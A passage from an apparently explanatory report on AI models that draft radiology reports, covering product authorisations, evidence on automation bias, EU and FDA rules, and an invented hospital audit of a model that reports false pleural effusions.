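| a2z-Drafter, for CT scans | EU medical-device certificate, announced November 2026; not FDA-cleared | The company is offering it to EU providers |

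Breakthrough designation gives a company priority review and more contact with the FDA, but not permission to sell the product. a2z Radiology AI's European product drafts reports from 182 findings, but the company doesn't describe it as a VLM.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* (2026) states that Cognita's VLMs, in research use, had drafted reports for nearly eight million exams by 22 October 2026, averaging more than 37,000 a day. At that volume, a serious error that survived review in 0.1% of reports would affect 37 patients a day.

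The company also compared its models with radiologists' original reports on 237,905 past exams. In *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* (2026), it reports that the models found additional expert-confirmed cases of all 50 conditions tested, including 46.5% more cases of pneumothorax on chest X-rays. This measure doesn't subtract the cases that radiologists found and the models missed. The company says the models' serious error rates were comparable to or lower than the radiologists', but calls those data preliminary. The radiologists wrote the original reports without AI, so the comparison doesn't show how radiologists respond to an incorrect AI draft.

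Authorisation wouldn't show whether a product helps patients either. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a review that found only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested on whether they improve patients' health.

None of these products is for driving. The driving experiments discussed earlier used simulators and recorded images, so they can't show which production cars rely on a VLM. A carmaker considering a supplier's model would need the supplier's road-test evidence.

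### Whether reviewers catch false descriptions

Radiologists may accept a fluent draft too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Aidoc (2026) calls it a known risk of generative AI in reporting. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, raised the same concern with Palmer and said the models can still invent findings.

MedImaging describes a study in which five radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI drafts. Their sensitivities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them. Their specificities ranged from 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts and from 85.2% to 87.3% with them. The least sensitive reader must have gained at least 16.9 percentage points in sensitivity, and the most specific reader must have lost at least 6.1 in specificity. Both changes are consistent with readers moving towards the drafts,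 but the researchers didn't insert false drafts to test whether readers would accept them.

Evidence from routine work has the same gap. At Northwestern Medicine, a model drafted reports for all plain X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. Physics World reports a 15.5% gain in documentation efficiency with no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but an overall accuracy figure doesn't measure how often a radiologist accepted a false sentence in a draft.

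To measure this, a hospital could plant invented findings and omissions in some drafts and compare the final reports with those written for the same films without a draft. Radiologists may catch most draft errors and still report more false findings than they would without drafts. If a model invents an effusion on 5% of healthy films and radiologists accept 30% of those drafts, 1.5% of healthy films get a false effusion from the model. If radiologists working alone report false effusions on 2% of healthy films, and correct drafts don't change that rate, the total rises to 3.4%. Correct drafts would have to cut the radiologists' own error rate to about 0.5% to bring the total back to 2%.

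Showing reviewers a heat map could make them worse at catching errors. Khosravi points out that such maps can look equally convincing when a model's weights are random. A hospital should test reviewers with and without the map before assuming that it helps.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which still include AI medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Medical-device law already applies to AI medical devices.

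The FDA's position is less settled. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes no policy and sets no expectations for evidence. Comments closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds. The FDA still has an earlier guidance document on AI devices in general on its agenda to finalise.

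The EU column below follows the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Subject | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Article 15 requires an appropriate level throughout the system's life, with the figures in the instructions | The general guidance recommends validation across representative populations |
| Transparency | Article 13 requires instructions that let users interpret the output and know its limits | The general guidance asks developers to describe the model's architecture |
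| Human oversight | Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, and names automation bias | The discussion paper treats a device as riskier the more independently it acts |
| Monitoring | Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | The general guidance calls for monitoring for drift; the discussion paper considers repeated benchmarking and clinician review of samples |

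Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* summarises the general guidance, and Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) gives the monitoring options in the discussion paper. The discussion paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That change would make it more important for hospitals to detect missed findings.

Neither regulator specifically asks for probes, patching or other evidence about why a model gave an answer. The AI Act requires technical documentation of a system's design and general logic, which need not explain individual answers. The FDA paper proposes benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. A manufacturer could still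 submit an internal analysis to explain a failure or justify a restriction.

The EU rules may change again before 2028. The Commission can limit duties that duplicate product laws offering the same level of protection, and a separate proposal would make medical-device law the main framework for medical AI. For cars, the 2024 Act already leaves most detailed requirements to vehicle-approval law.

### An invented audit, from complaint to decision

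In this invented example, a radiologist complains that the model drafted "small left effusion" for a patient whose ultrasound that day showed no fluid. The request contained the phrase "known left effusion". The hospital runs the open model on its own computers, so it can inspect the model's activations.

The team first saves the film, the full prompt and the version number, then runs each version of the request 20 times. The model answers "Yes" to the original request every time. It answers "Yes" once when the false history is removed, and twice when the history is replaced with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The false history therefore caused this error.

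Next, the hospital sets its thresholds. For drafts that a radiologist reviews, the upper 95% limit must be below 10% for both missed and false effusions. For use without review, it must be no higher than 1%. The hospital then tests one film per patient.

| Films and request | False effusions | Missed effusions |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, no history | 12 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| Upright, false history | 84 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
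| Lying down, no history | 9 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

The two problems have different causes. On the 84 upright films where the model reported an effusion that wasn't there, a probe correctly classifies 79 as having no fluid. Blocking every attention head's access to the false history changes 70 of the 84 answers to "No", while blocking a different part of the request of the same length changes five. On films of patients lying down, linear and non-linear probes trained on other such films do little better than chance, even when the patches are kept separate. For these films, the encoder probably doesn't capture enough information about the fluid, so changing the prompt is unlikely to help.

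The hospital decides to remove the clinical history from each request before the model receives it. On upright films from 600 new patients, the model now reports 13 false effusions in 300 healthy films and misses 16 of 300 real ones. The upper limits on these error rates are about 7% and 8%, low enough for drafts with review but far too high for use without it. On 100 hazy films with a true history, removing the history raises the model's misses from 14 to 22, though the radiologist can still read it.

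Radiologists' review of the draft reports needs its own test. Radiologists accept 30 of 150 false effusions planted in the drafts, while other radiologists who read the same 150 films without a draft report effusions on only 6. When radiologists must record their own answer about fluid before opening the draft, they report effusions on 8. The hospital requires this step, although it uses up some of the time the draft saves.

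The decisions are:

- Reject: no use without a radiologist, and no drafts for patients lying down.
- Restrict: upright films only, with the history removed. If the file doesn't record the patient's position, the software produces no draft.
- Add review: radiologists record their own answer about fluid first.
- Monitor: each month, a second radiologist reads randomly chosen films without the drafts until 100 show an effusion. The hospital pauses the model if it missed 11 or more.
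- Approve: this version, under these conditions only.

If the true miss rate stays at 5%, the monthly check will raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the rate rises to 15%, the check has about a 90% chance of detecting the increase in the first month. Any change to the weights, prompt or image software suspends the approval until the new version passes the same tests on new patients.
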